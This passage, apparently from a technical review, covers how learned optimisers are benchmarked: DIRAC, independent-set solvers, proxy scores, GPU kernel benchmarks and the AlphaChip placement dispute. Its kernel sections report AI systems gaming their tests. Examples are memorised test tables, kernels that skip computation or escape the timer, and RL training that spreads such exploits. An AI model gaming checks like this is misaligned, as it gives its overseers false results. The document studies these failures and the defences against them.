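Giving both methods the same number of starts does not give them the same running time either. For a side of 20, Fan and colleagues report that DIRAC took 417 seconds for 10 starts, while parallel tempering took three hours for the 5,360 starts it needed to reach the same energy. A DIRAC start therefore took about 42 seconds and a parallel-tempering start about two, a ratio of 21. By these figures, their parallel tempering attempted only about 4,000 spin flips a second. Compiled programs for this task ordinarily attempt millions, so a faster implementation of parallel tempering might have removed DIRAC's time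 advantage.

Several of the same researchers have since extended the approach to couplings that involve more than two spins at once (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing p-spin models through hypergraph neural networks and deep reinforcement learning*). They report that their system consistently outperforms thermal annealing methods, which are again the main rivals.

### When a greedy rule wins

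In 2022, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber published a graph neural network for independent sets and other problems, and reported that it matched or outperformed existing solvers on graphs with up to millions of nodes. For each graph, the program adjusted the network to lower a smoothed version of the problem's objective, without reinforcement learning or solved examples. On independent sets, the researchers compared the network with one classical algorithm, whose running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of nodes.

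Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, ran the greedy fewest-neighbours rule on the same kind of random graph, in which every node has three neighbours or every node has five. With five neighbours per node, the rule's sets were 6% larger than the network's. On a graph with a million nodes, the rule was more than 10,000 times as fast, even though it ran on a laptop. They proposed comparison with the rule as a minimum test for every new method.

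In their reply to the comment, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) objected that greedy rules do especially well on graphs with so few lines, and that their own method also handles other problems. On standard maximum-cut instances, for example, it came within about 1% of the best heuristic they listed. They also replaced the network with another common type and raised the penalty for choosing neighbouring nodes. With three neighbours per node, the new sets reached 94.7% of a theoretical upper limit, matching the greedy rule, but with five neighbours a small gap remained.

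This reply shows that the first network was not the best of its kind. But matching a greedy rule is a modest result when stronger classical methods exist, and Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had already listed some. On graphs with three neighbours per node, simulated annealing reaches 98.4% of the same limit, and physicists calculate that the true optimum is near 99.0%. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi concluded that these graphs are probably easy, and suggested tests on graphs with more than 16 neighbours per node.

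The two sides also disagreed about speed. After simplifying a slow final check, Schuetz and colleagues found that their running time grew as n<sup>0.8</sup>, compared with n<sup>1.15</sup> for the greedy rule. The lower exponent means that the network becomes faster on large enough graphs, but they may have to be very large. Each tenfold increase in n reduces the greedy rule's speed advantage by a factor of 10<sup>0.35</sup>, or about 2.2. If the rule were 100 times as fast on some graph, the network would match its speed only on graphs about 500,000 times larger.

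A solver's distance from a theoretical limit can be a misleading measure of its performance. *On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms* (2026) shows that simple algorithms for independent sets in random graphs approach their predicted limiting performance extremely slowly as the number of neighbours per node grows. It therefore recommends comparing a neural solver with the results that simple local algorithms reach on graphs of the same size.

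### Broader comparisons

A dispute about one system may arise from one bad choice of rival method, but MaxCut-Bench, a maximum-cut benchmark by Nath and Kuhnle, tests several learned heuristics on the same graphs. These include four common types of random graph and harder ones, such as spin glasses and standard test graphs, with 70 to 2,000 nodes. Several learned heuristics failed to beat a naive greedy algorithm, and only one, ANYCSP, consistently did better than tabu search. The benchmark shows that most of the published learned heuristics it tested had not beaten a simple classical method, but not that reinforcement learning cannot, because ANYCSP was trained by reinforcement learning to revise complete solutions.

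In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) did the equivalent for independent sets, with newer systems. They trained each learned solver on 4,000 graphs of the same kind as the test graphs, which avoids distribution shift. LwD learned by reinforcement learning. LTFT used a related method, a GFlowNet, which learns to produce solutions with probabilities proportional to their rewards. DIFUSCO learned from solved examples. These solvers and the greedy rule each returned the best of 20 attempts, while the classical solver KaMIS ran on a single processor thread. The figures show the average number of nodes chosen, so higher is better.

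| Graphs | Greedy rule | KaMIS | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes, 10 neighbours on average | 303.25 | 316.13 | 311.25 | 297.00 | 303.88 |
| Random, 1,000 nodes, 30 neighbours | 151.00 | 163.75 | 158.38 | 150.00 | 143.75 |
| Random, 3,000 nodes, 30 neighbours | 451.88 | 493.13 | 473.25 | 449.00 | 413.38 |
| Deliberately hard, 800 to 1,200 nodes | 39.16 | 42.95 | 32.55 | 38.32 | 36.22 |

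LwD, the oldest learned solver in the test, beat the greedy rule on all three random sets but fell 17% behind it on the hard graphs. LTFT's results stayed close to the greedy rule's throughout because it had largely learned the same rule. Wu and colleagues found that on most random graphs with 30 or more neighbours per node, LTFT picked a node with the fewest remaining neighbours in over 85% of its steps. Almost every method did equally well on two collections of real networks, so those instances could not be used to tell a good solver from a simple one.

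Adding a classical local search at the end raised DIFUSCO's result on the second set from 143.75 to 150.62, still below the plain greedy rule. Programs written by language models did slightly better than KaMIS on FrontierCO's easy instances, but none of the learned solvers in this comparison generally outperformed it.

### Plotting quality against time

If a test uses a single time limit, the choice of limit can decide which solver wins. Suppose one solver finds a decent solution in a second and then hardly improves, while another needs a minute to get started but ends with a better one. The first would win a ten-second test but lose a ten-minute one. A plot of solution quality against time lets users compare the solvers at whatever time they have.

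Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi (2025), in *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization*, plotted the probability of finding the lowest known energy of a spin glass against running time. Their learned method, global annealing, trains a network during the run to imitate the distribution of spin arrangements found so far, and does not use reinforcement learning. The method alternates between ordinary single-spin flips and network proposals that change all the spins at once.

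Global annealing was compared with simulated annealing and with population annealing, which cools many arrangements together and copies the better ones as the temperature falls. All three programs used the same software library and type of graphics processor, and the times included training. With 1,000 spins, global annealing beat simulated annealing on both instances tested, but population annealing was faster on most of 200 instances. On some of the hardest, population annealing failed to reach a 90% success rate within about nine minutes, while global annealing succeeded. With 2,744 spins, global annealing was clearly better on a set of ten instances. Its slowest case took less than 3,000 seconds, while population annealing's fastest took more than 2,000.

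This is good evidence that a learned component can beat strong general heuristics, partly because Del Bono and colleagues chose rivals that they could implement in the same way. They acknowledge that specialised code could speed up all the methods, which might change their ranking. Ten instances is also a small sample. But the result would have been much less convincing if they had not counted the training time. *IsingFormer* (2025), which uses a network to propose arrangements for parallel tempering, trains a new network for each spin glass and does not count that time. It calls the omission "a serious limitation shared by many neural optimizers".

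Running times are hard to compare when the methods use different hardware. Wu and colleagues allowed the learned solvers up to 96 hours on expensive graphics processors, including training, and the classical program KaMIS up to 24 hours on one processor thread. Converting both times to money or electricity helps, provided that the prices are stated and the classical program may use all the cores that the same money would buy.

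Xu and colleagues compare language-model program searches by the number of tokens they use. They count the tokens in every call, including calls that only write notes or check whether a program is new, and record the running total when each program appears. One run therefore gives the result at every smaller token limit. The counts also help explain why the archive did not help. Prompts that contained several old programs were so long that the ShinkaEvolve version tested only 27 programs per problem, compared with 96 for independent sampling.

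Developing a method also takes work. If a team tried ten network designs before the final one, a new user with a different problem may have to do the same.

### How many instances repay the training

A user with many similar instances can spread the training cost over all of them. Let T be the cost of training, l the learned solver's cost per instance and b the rival's. For N instances, the learned solver costs T + Nl in total and the rival costs Nb. The two are equal when

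T + Nl = Nb, so N = T/(b − l).

The formula assumes that both methods return solutions of equal quality, so b counts only the resources the rival needs to match the learned solver's quality. If b is not larger than l, the learned solver never saves enough to make up for the resources spent on training.

In an invented example, training takes 20,000 hours, the rival takes 1 hour per instance and the learned solver takes 0.1. Then N = 20,000/0.9, or about 22,200 instances. A company that solves 60 instances a day would take about a year to solve that many. The table, also with invented figures, shows how sensitive N is to these inputs. All computing time is in hours of the rival's computer.

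| Situation | T | b | l | Break-even N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 22,200 |
| Ten trial trainings of the same length come first | 220,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 244,400 |
| The learned solver's hardware costs five times as much per hour | 100,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 200,000 |
| A better rival needs only 0.2 hours | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 200,000 |
| A better rival needs only 0.1 hours | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | never |

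If the instances change so much that the network needs retraining every year, the company has to reach the break-even number within each year.

Fan and colleagues argued that it was reasonable to leave out DIRAC's training time, because one training serves any number of grids of the same dimension. The training took only 2.5 hours. For a side of 20, DIRAC runs in 0.116 hours and parallel tempering in 3, so N is 2.5/(3 − 0.116), or 0.87, and DIRAC makes up its training time on the first instance. The speed of the parallel-tempering program matters far more here than the training time. If that program were ten times as fast, N would rise to 14, and if it were 26 times as fast, DIRAC would never make up its training time on such instances.

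### Random seeds and the best of many runs

Chance affects reinforcement learning through the network's initial parameters, the training instances and the actions the policy samples. Because the policy generates its own training examples, early luck can influence all later training. Researchers control these random choices with a number called a seed, and the same program can produce a good policy with one seed and a poor one with another. Gideoni and colleagues cite Henderson and colleagues' finding that chance and differences in implementation could give the same reinforcement-learning method meaningfully different results. The dispute over chip placement is also partly about seeds and computing budgets.

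A claim about a training method therefore needs several complete training runs. Running one trained network many times shows how much its solutions vary, but not whether another training run would produce an equally good network. A report should give the number of training runs and the result of each, or at least the mean and standard deviation of the results. The standard deviation s describes how much the results differ between training runs. The uncertainty of a mean over k runs is smaller, about s/√k, so the report should state which of the two follows a "±" sign.

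The same arithmetic applies to any randomised search. Xu and colleagues tested a variant of their refinement method that starts later attempts from the best program found so far. The variant scored 1,542 points with a standard deviation of 88, and plain refinement scored 1,560 with a standard deviation of 22. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is √(88²/3 + 22²/3), or about 52 points. The 18-point difference is therefore no evidence that either method is better.

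The choice of test problems adds further uncertainty, which Xu and colleagues accounted for by resampling. They drew problems at random with replacement, then drew runs for each problem, and recalculated the difference in scores. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the differences as a range that reflects chance in both the problems and the runs. They also recorded their predictions before each experiment, so they could not choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

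Reporting only the best run hides this spread and favours whichever method had more attempts. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 10 runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.2 better. In MaxCut-Bench, most methods returned the best of 50 starts, while S2V-DQN and a simple greedy rule had one run each. S2V-DQN can be compared fairly with the greedy rule, but the gap between it and the other methods is partly due to its having only one attempt. The rival should have as many attempts as the learned solver or, if their attempts need different amounts of computation, as many as fit within the same total.

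Selecting a winner with a noisy score causes a related error. Gideoni and colleagues examined searches for programs that make several language-model calls to answer mathematics competition questions. The searches had chosen winners using three evaluations of each program. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated each winner ten times, the winners' accuracy on the questions used for selection fell, because the searches had partly selected for luck. ShinkaEvolve's apparent difference from random sampling also vanished, and all the automated searches did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote among repeated answers.

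A company may still train ten policies and use the best, as long as it chooses the policy on one set of instances and measures its performance on another. T in the break-even formula then includes all ten trainings. When a search seeks a single record, only the best run's result matters, but the total still includes the resources used by every run.

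## Checking that the score measures what is wanted

Measuring a winner again shows whether it won by luck, but doesn't help if the score is wrong. Suppose one candidate program in 10,000 triggers a fault in the test that makes it appear 100 times as fast as the original, while the best legitimate program is three times as fast. A researcher who tests ten programs has a 0.1% chance of triggering the fault, but a search through 100,000 will almost certainly trigger it and return a program that triggers it as the best result. Reinforcement learning increases the risk because it makes whatever earned a high reward more probable. This problem is commonly called reward hacking, a term also used by NIST, the US standards agency.

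*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compared coding agents' scores on tests they could run with their scores on tests they couldn't. The share of cases in which only the score on the tests they could run improved rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents of the same kind 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones, and longer searches did not reliably close the gap. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, although some of it may come from ordinary bugs.

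### Three ways a score can fail

A delivery company that wants its drivers to finish sooner can't send vans out to test every plan, so the optimiser needs a score that a computer can calculate.

The company might choose total distance as a proxy cost, an easily computed quantity used in place of the one that matters. Distance is a poor measure of the goal if the shortest routes follow slow streets.

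Working hours are the right quantity for a simulator to estimate, but the simulator may not match reality. If it leaves out rush-hour traffic, the score won't penalise routes for taking vans into the town centre at half past eight.

The evaluation program may accept a plan that doesn't do the task. If it adds up the hours but doesn't check that each customer appears on a route, the plan with the best score leaves every van in the depot.

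These failures need different checks. Even a perfect simulator would give the empty plan zero hours, and a strict check for missing customers would not make distance a better guide to working time.

### Testing a proxy by rank correlation

To choose between solutions, an optimiser needs a proxy that puts them in the right order. Kendall's coefficient, τ, measures how well it does so. Take n solutions and measure both the proxy and the real quantity for each. Then go through every pair. A pair is concordant if both measures prefer the same solution and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties,

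τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The denominator is the number of pairs. The coefficient is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

In this invented example, lower is better in both columns.

| Plan | Distance (km) | Measured driver-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 31 |
| B | 410 | 30 |
| C | 420 | 29 |
| D | 480 | 36 |
| E | 560 | 41 |

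Five plans make ten pairs. The ranking by distance puts A above B and C, and B above C. The ranking by hours reverses these three pairs, so they are discordant. The other seven (AD, AE, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE) are concordant. Therefore τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

All the agreement comes from pairs that include D or E, which no decent optimiser would return. Among A, B and C, τ is −1, and minimising distance selects the slowest of the three. In a larger sample, τ can be close to 1 even when the proxy misorders the best solutions. If a proxy orders 100 solutions correctly except that it reverses the best ten, only 45 of the 4,950 pairs are discordant and τ is 0.98. The optimiser would still return the tenth-best solution.

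The correlation should therefore be measured on solutions like those the optimiser finds, such as the best 20 distinct ones from several runs. A stronger optimiser may reach a region where the proxy behaves differently, so the test needs repeating whenever the optimiser improves. Good solutions also differ little in the real quantity, so measurement noise can lower τ, and each solution may need several measurements. Five solutions are too few, because a proxy unrelated to the goal would reach a τ of 0.4 or more 24% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time on 20 solutions. The dispute over AlphaChip is partly about how well the proxy cost correlates with the quality of the finished chip.

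### Fast programs that skipped the work

The clearest recent failures come from attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks. A kernel is a small program that carries out an individual calculation on one of these chips. KernelBench, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2025, contains 250 tasks. Each task is to write a faster replacement for a reference program that gives the same output. The reference programs are written with PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. The score is the speed-up, calculated as the reference program's running time divided by the replacement's.

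In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing kernels in CUDA, the language used to program NVIDIA's chips. It used language-model program search without reinforcement learning. Several language models wrote and revised kernels, and the system built on the fastest ones that passed the tests. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times over all 250 tasks. On the project page, Lange and colleagues highlighted speed-ups of 381 and 147 times on two kinds of calculation.

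The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on 24 February, four days after the date on the paper, that a Twitter user had tested the kernels and found that the system had discovered a memory fault in the evaluation code. Lange and colleagues added a correction explaining that the fault let kernels avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases", and they made the evaluation stricter. A small percentage hardly changes a median, but it can account for the most extreme results, because a kernel that skips the work can be faster than any kernel that does it.

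In September, Sakana AI published a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested a revised system, again without reinforcement learning, on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when the team excluded tasks with known flaws. In some of the flawed tasks, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could swamp them. Some kernels had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

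*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write kernels, with the speed-up as the reward. The initial results contained a timing error. A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at the same time, but KernelBench timed only the main one. In 82 of the 250 kernels, work ran on other streams and could continue after the timer stopped. The measured speed-up averaged 18-fold across all 250 kernels. If the other 168 averaged about 3-fold, these 82 must have averaged almost 50-fold.

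Some kernels written during training returned an object that delayed the calculation until the correctness check read the result, after the timing had ended. Others reduced the size of the task or returned stored results. Li and colleagues changed the timing to wait for every stream to finish, and added checks that the output exists when the timing ends. The table compares the speed-ups in an earlier abstract of *CUDA-L1* with those in the November 2026 version.

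| Version and rival | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier abstract, KernelBench's reference programs | 17.7 | not stated | 449 |
| November 2026, the same reference programs | 3.12 | 1.42 | 120 |
| November 2026, automatically compiled PyTorch | 2.77 | 1.72 | 69.0 |
| November 2026, PyTorch with pre-recorded instructions | 2.81 | 1.20 | 97.9 |

The revised mean in the second row is still more than twice the median because a few kernels have very large speed-ups. A reader who commented on the paper's web page tested five randomly chosen kernels. After correcting the measurements and removing settings that PyTorch could also have used, the reader found speed-ups below 1.5, which is consistent with the revised median. Reinforcement learning did contribute something, since the model's median speed-up before that stage of training was 1.09 and its mean 1.36.

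### How training spreads an exploit

CUDA-L1 learns from groups of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and receive 0, while one passes by using a trick and receives 1. The trick's adjusted reward is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26, so the update strongly favours the trick.

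*Kevin (2025)* reports this effect in work on another kernel-writing model trained by reinforcement learning. A small model couldn't write correct kernels, so copies of the PyTorch reference were probably the only attempts that earned a positive reward, and training reinforced them. The developers switched to a stronger model and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations. AutoTriton was also trained by reinforcement learning, and *Dr. Kernel (2026)* reports that about 10% of the kernels it wrote for KernelBench's simplest tasks still exploited the tests.

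Li and colleagues cap the adjusted reward at 1.5, less than half the 3.87 in the example. The cap slows the spread of an exploit, but it applies equally to a genuine breakthrough.

### Stricter kernel tests in 2026

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked each of seven language models for five kernels per task, with no further training or search, and kept the fastest correct one. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speed-up of 1.43 under KernelBench's usual rules. Under stricter rules its average was 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch.

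Most of the fall came from an unrealistic test set-up. KernelBench ran PyTorch without a faster mode of matrix arithmetic that users can switch on with one line of code. Turning this mode on affected about twice as many tasks as the stricter correctness checks did. Language models can still beat PyTorch on some tasks. In a lower-precision format, where PyTorch uses fast matrix circuits by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on tasks that combine several operations.

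The stricter checks multiplied the usual inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. They showed that GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, returned its inputs unchanged. The usual inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel had passed with a speed-up of 374.

In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found faults in the same benchmark that new inputs would not have exposed. One task is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers in a row, the correct outputs average about 0.0000025, but the checker allowed errors of 0.01. A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes, as it does on three more of the 60 tasks they examined. One kernel filled in only 0.3% of the output and was credited with a 283-fold speed-up. Another processed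 each row in separate pieces, so each row of its output added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days, Agarwal and colleagues thought this second kernel was their best result. Both kernels came from ordinary sampling, without any search for a higher score.

### Safeguards and their limits

An optimiser should not be able to alter the program that scores it. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) runs each submitted kernel in its own process and prepares the reference outputs elsewhere. It also checks that the timing functions haven't changed, supplies fresh copies of the inputs, and uses a language model to inspect the code. With these safeguards, Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of the submissions from a system of language-model agents that searched for faster kernels. They do not report training the agents by reinforcement learning.

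The safeguards have drawbacks. Lin and colleagues ban using several streams, which rules out some legitimate speed-ups. Some submissions contained ready-made machine code, which a reviewer of the source can't read. Language-model reviewers also make mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues had two of them examine 453 fast kernels, both flagged the same six, two of which were legitimate.

Another check is to compare a kernel's running time with a theoretical limit. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the chip could do the necessary arithmetic and move the data. A running time below this limit suggests an exploit or an error in the calculation. Agarwal and colleagues investigated the speed-up of 283 because it was physically impossible. This check does not catch modest false gains, such as the speed-up of 1.74 for the kernel whose rows added up to 384.

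Correctness tests need inputs that the optimiser has not used and an error limit scaled to the size of the correct output. Agarwal and colleagues divide the size of the error by the size of the correct output and require the result to be below 2%, so an output of zeros fails with an error of 100%. They also test known properties, such as whether softmax rows add up to 1. Any finite set of tests can miss a fault, but for some discovered algorithms a formal proof can replace the tests. Hidden tests also lose their value if the optimiser receives their results. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which tests it failed could adjust to those tests without correcting the underlying bug.

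Correctness should be a condition for receiving any score, not one term in a sum. Suppose the score is the speed-up minus 10 points for each per cent of wrong outputs. A kernel with a speed-up of 100 and 5% wrong outputs then scores 50, while a correct kernel with a speed-up of 3 scores only 3. Lin and colleagues give an incorrect kernel zero regardless of its speed. Such a condition is only as reliable as the correctness check, as KernelBench shows, since it also required correct outputs. Giving every failed attempt zero also doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures, and the resulting shortage of legitimately earned rewards let copying spread in the early *Kevin* experiments. For tours and schedules, masking invalid choices can often avoid this problem.

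The last safeguard is to measure the real quantity for the few solutions that remain. For kernels, this is usually the running time of a whole program. If a kernel accounts for a share s of that time and becomes σ times as fast, the saving is

s(1 − 1/σ).

Agarwal and colleagues confirmed that kernels written by GPT-5.6 were faster on 22 of 56 KernelBench tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.235 times. The kind of work these kernels could replace took up 8.9% of the running time of a language model with 70 billion parameters, so making all of it 1.235 times as fast would save 1.7% of the total. The researchers project a gain of roughly 1% for such models and 8.6% for a system that recommends products or films, where more of the work is replaceable.

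These are still calculations, whereas *RealisticTritonBench (2026)* installs each kernel in the full software that runs a language model, then measures the response times and the accuracy of the answers. The delivery company would need a trial on the road to get comparable measurements. These are too slow to guide a search of thousands of candidates, and a company that used them repeatedly to choose between candidates would start selecting for luck again.

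Direct measurement can also go wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found ten errors in their own measurements, two of which hid real gains. In one case, their timing program let the chip idle between runs, which slowed its clock and led them to wrongly withdraw a real speed-up. They caught four of the ten errors by running a kernel they knew to be good through the whole evaluation. A kernel that does nothing is an equally useful test, since it should always fail.

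## Chip placement: one disputed result examined in full

Engineers can measure how well a chip layout works only after software has placed every component and routed every wire. That takes too long for a program that learns from thousands of attempts, so the program has to use a faster estimate, called a proxy cost. In 2021, Google researchers reported that a reinforcement learning system trained this way, later named AlphaChip, had produced layouts at least as good as those of human designers. Researchers outside Google have since compared it with other methods on public designs, and the resulting dispute involves most of the checks described so far.

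### Macro placement

A chip design consists mainly of standard cells, which are tiny circuits for simple operations, and macros, which are much larger blocks such as memories. BlackParrot, a public processor design, has about 700,000 standard cells and 220 macros. Macro placement is the NP-hard problem of choosing positions for the macros on a rectangular canvas so that none overlap and the cells and wires fit well around them.

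Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, explains the usual estimate of the wire needed to connect a group of points. It is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them:

HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y).

The smallest upright rectangle around connected points at (1, 1), (3, 6) and (4, 2) has a width plus height of 3 + 5 = 8. The total of these values over all groups of connected points correlates reasonably well with the length of the finished wires.

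A good placement needs more than short connections, because packing components tightly leaves too little room for wires and forces some to take detours. Signals must also arrive before the chip's clock starts the next step. A signal's slack is the time it has to spare, which is negative if the signal is late. Total negative slack adds up the lateness across the design, so values closer to zero are better. It is hard to predict before the wires are routed, because it depends on which wires take detours and which run side by side.

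### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip builds a layout from an empty canvas and receives one reward at the end (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2025).

1. The program divides the canvas into a grid and groups closely connected standard cells into clusters. For one version of Ariane, another public processor, this turns 83,000 cells into 799 clusters.
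2. The policy places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell.
3. Once all the macros are in place, a force model positions the clusters. It treats connections as springs and looks for positions where the forces balance.
4. The program calculates a proxy cost and uses its negative as the reward.

In the tests below, the proxy cost is

W + 0.5D + 0.5C,

where W is the estimated wire length, scaled to allow comparison between designs. D measures how full the most crowded tenth of the grid is, and C measures the demand for wiring space in the most congested twentieth.

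AlphaChip trains its policy with a policy-gradient method. Despite its name, it has no opponent and no tree search. It can train from scratch on the target chip, or pre-train on other chips and then continue training (fine-tune) on the target.

### The original claims

Mirhoseini and colleagues presented the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, June 2021). They pre-trained it on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and reported results on five test blocks. Each layout took less than six hours. They compared AlphaChip with human designers, simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges and spreads them apart. According to the paper, AlphaChip's layouts matched or surpassed the human ones in power, performance and area.

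The test was realistic because Google needed to design these blocks. But the blocks are private, so nobody outside Google can repeat the test. Markov points out that the six hours exclude pre-training, that the paper doesn't describe the human designers' experience or effort, and that five blocks is a small sample for measures as noisy as timing. The paper also gives no finished-chip measurements for simulated annealing. These gaps weaken the evidence for the claims, but they don't show that AlphaChip's layouts were poor.

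Markov also criticises the method itself. AlphaChip places macros one at a time and does not move them afterwards, whereas annealing can move a macro after placing it and programs like RePlAce move many components together. AlphaChip's grid can also push small macros apart. On IBM10, a public 2004 design with macros of many sizes, the reinforcement-learning layout had a wire length of 44.1, compared with 27.5 for RePlAce. A grid should do less harm on designs like Ariane, whose macros are all the same size.

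*Stronger Baselines*, a 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues, a second team at Google, reported that well-implemented annealing outperformed the method in tests using an internal version of the code. According to Markov, the tests included 20 private TPU blocks, which makes the study relevant to Google's own designs but no easier for outsiders to check.

### A test on public designs

Google released part of the code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training, but two essential components, the force model and the calculation of the proxy cost, were available only as a compiled program. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego reconstructed both for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Their updated study, accepted by a peer-reviewed journal in December 2025, is the most detailed outside test so far.

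Cheng and colleagues used the chip designs Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, the last of which has 324 macros and over 2.5 million standard cells. They prepared each design for an open 45-nanometre manufacturing technology, a commercial 12-nanometre one and an academic 7-nanometre one, which gave nine cases. Smaller numbers denote newer generations.

The researchers compared seven sources of layouts. Three were versions of AlphaChip: one trained from scratch, one fine-tuned from a network that Google had pre-trained and released in August 2024, and one that the researchers pre-trained themselves, for the Ariane cases only. The others were simulated annealing, RePlAce, a commercial placer from the design-software company Cadence, and human experts. The annealing program made 80 runs in parallel and periodically replaced the weaker ones with copies of the best eight. For every layout,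 Cadence's software then placed the standard cells, routed all the wires and made final improvements. The 2021 paper reported measurements from an earlier stage, before detailed routing.

The ranking for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre technology depends strongly on the measure. Lower is better for cost and wire length.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) | CPU-hours |
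|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, Google's pre-training | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | not applicable |

Across the nine cases, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six and a version of AlphaChip in three. All three AlphaChip wins were on MemPool Group, so the result is closer to annealing winning on two of three designs than to it winning six of nine independent tests. Cheng and colleagues limited annealing to about 12 hours, so it ran a quarter as many iterations on MemPool Group as on Ariane. AlphaChip trained for about 90 hours or more on MemPool Group, so annealing might have done better there with more time.

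Cadence's placer produced the shortest routed wires in every case except Ariane at 45 nanometres, where annealing's were 2% shorter. The test may have favoured Cadence's placer, because Cadence's software first refined each circuit around a layout from that placer, and every method then received the refined circuit. Neither AlphaChip nor annealing had that advantage, so it doesn't explain why annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases.

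AlphaChip did best against annealing on timing. Cheng and colleagues write that the pre-trained version had better total negative slack in six of the nine cases, although their table supports at most five. Human layouts were the best or tied for the best by this measure in most cases, and each took less than 12 hours to make.

The table's CPU-hours count one graphics processor as ten CPUs, a conversion taken from the 2021 paper. By that measure, the pre-trained AlphaChip used 24 times as much computation as annealing on BlackParrot and about 8,000 times as much as Cadence's placer. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, AlphaChip's 64-hour run would cost about $2,100 and annealing's 11-hour run about $36. These figures exclude Google's pre-training.

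Part of the difference arises because Cheng and colleagues allowed AlphaChip 400 training iterations, twice the suggested number. Halving its computation would still leave it using 12 times as much as annealing. Their hardware was also about 2.6 times slower than the set-up in Google's published log for Ariane. Correcting for both would shorten a 36-hour run on Ariane to about seven hours, close to the original claim of under six. The test therefore doesn't contradict that claim for designs of Ariane's size, but Cadence's placer needed about three minutes for the same design.

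### A better score, a worse chip

The human layout of BlackParrot had the worst proxy cost in the table but the best timing. It had 22% less routed wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip's layout, but this lowered its proxy cost by only 0.012 because the wire-length term is small. Its greater density and congestion added 0.305. The router still completed the human layout without breaking any of the manufacturing rules it checks, so the proxy penalised crowding that didn't prevent a good result.

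To test the proxy more systematically, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane at 7 nanometres, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. They used Kendall's coefficient, which measures how closely two rankings agree, to compare the proxy cost with each measurement of the routed chip.

| Measurement | Rank correlation with proxy cost |
|---|---|
| Routed wire length | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.32 |
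| Total negative slack | 0.09 |
| Area of the standard cells | 0.06 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.05 |

A coefficient of 0.40 means that the proxy ranks about 70% of pairs correctly, and one of 0.09 means about 55%, which is hardly better than guessing. With 30 layouts, a timing correlation this small can't be distinguished from zero. The sample rightly contains only good layouts, but they all come from one design.

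This weakness affects annealing too, since it minimised the same cost. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost on six cases, so it optimised AlphaChip's own objective better there, but this doesn't show that it made better chips. Lowering the proxy cost further with either method may do little to improve timing.

### How much the results vary by chance

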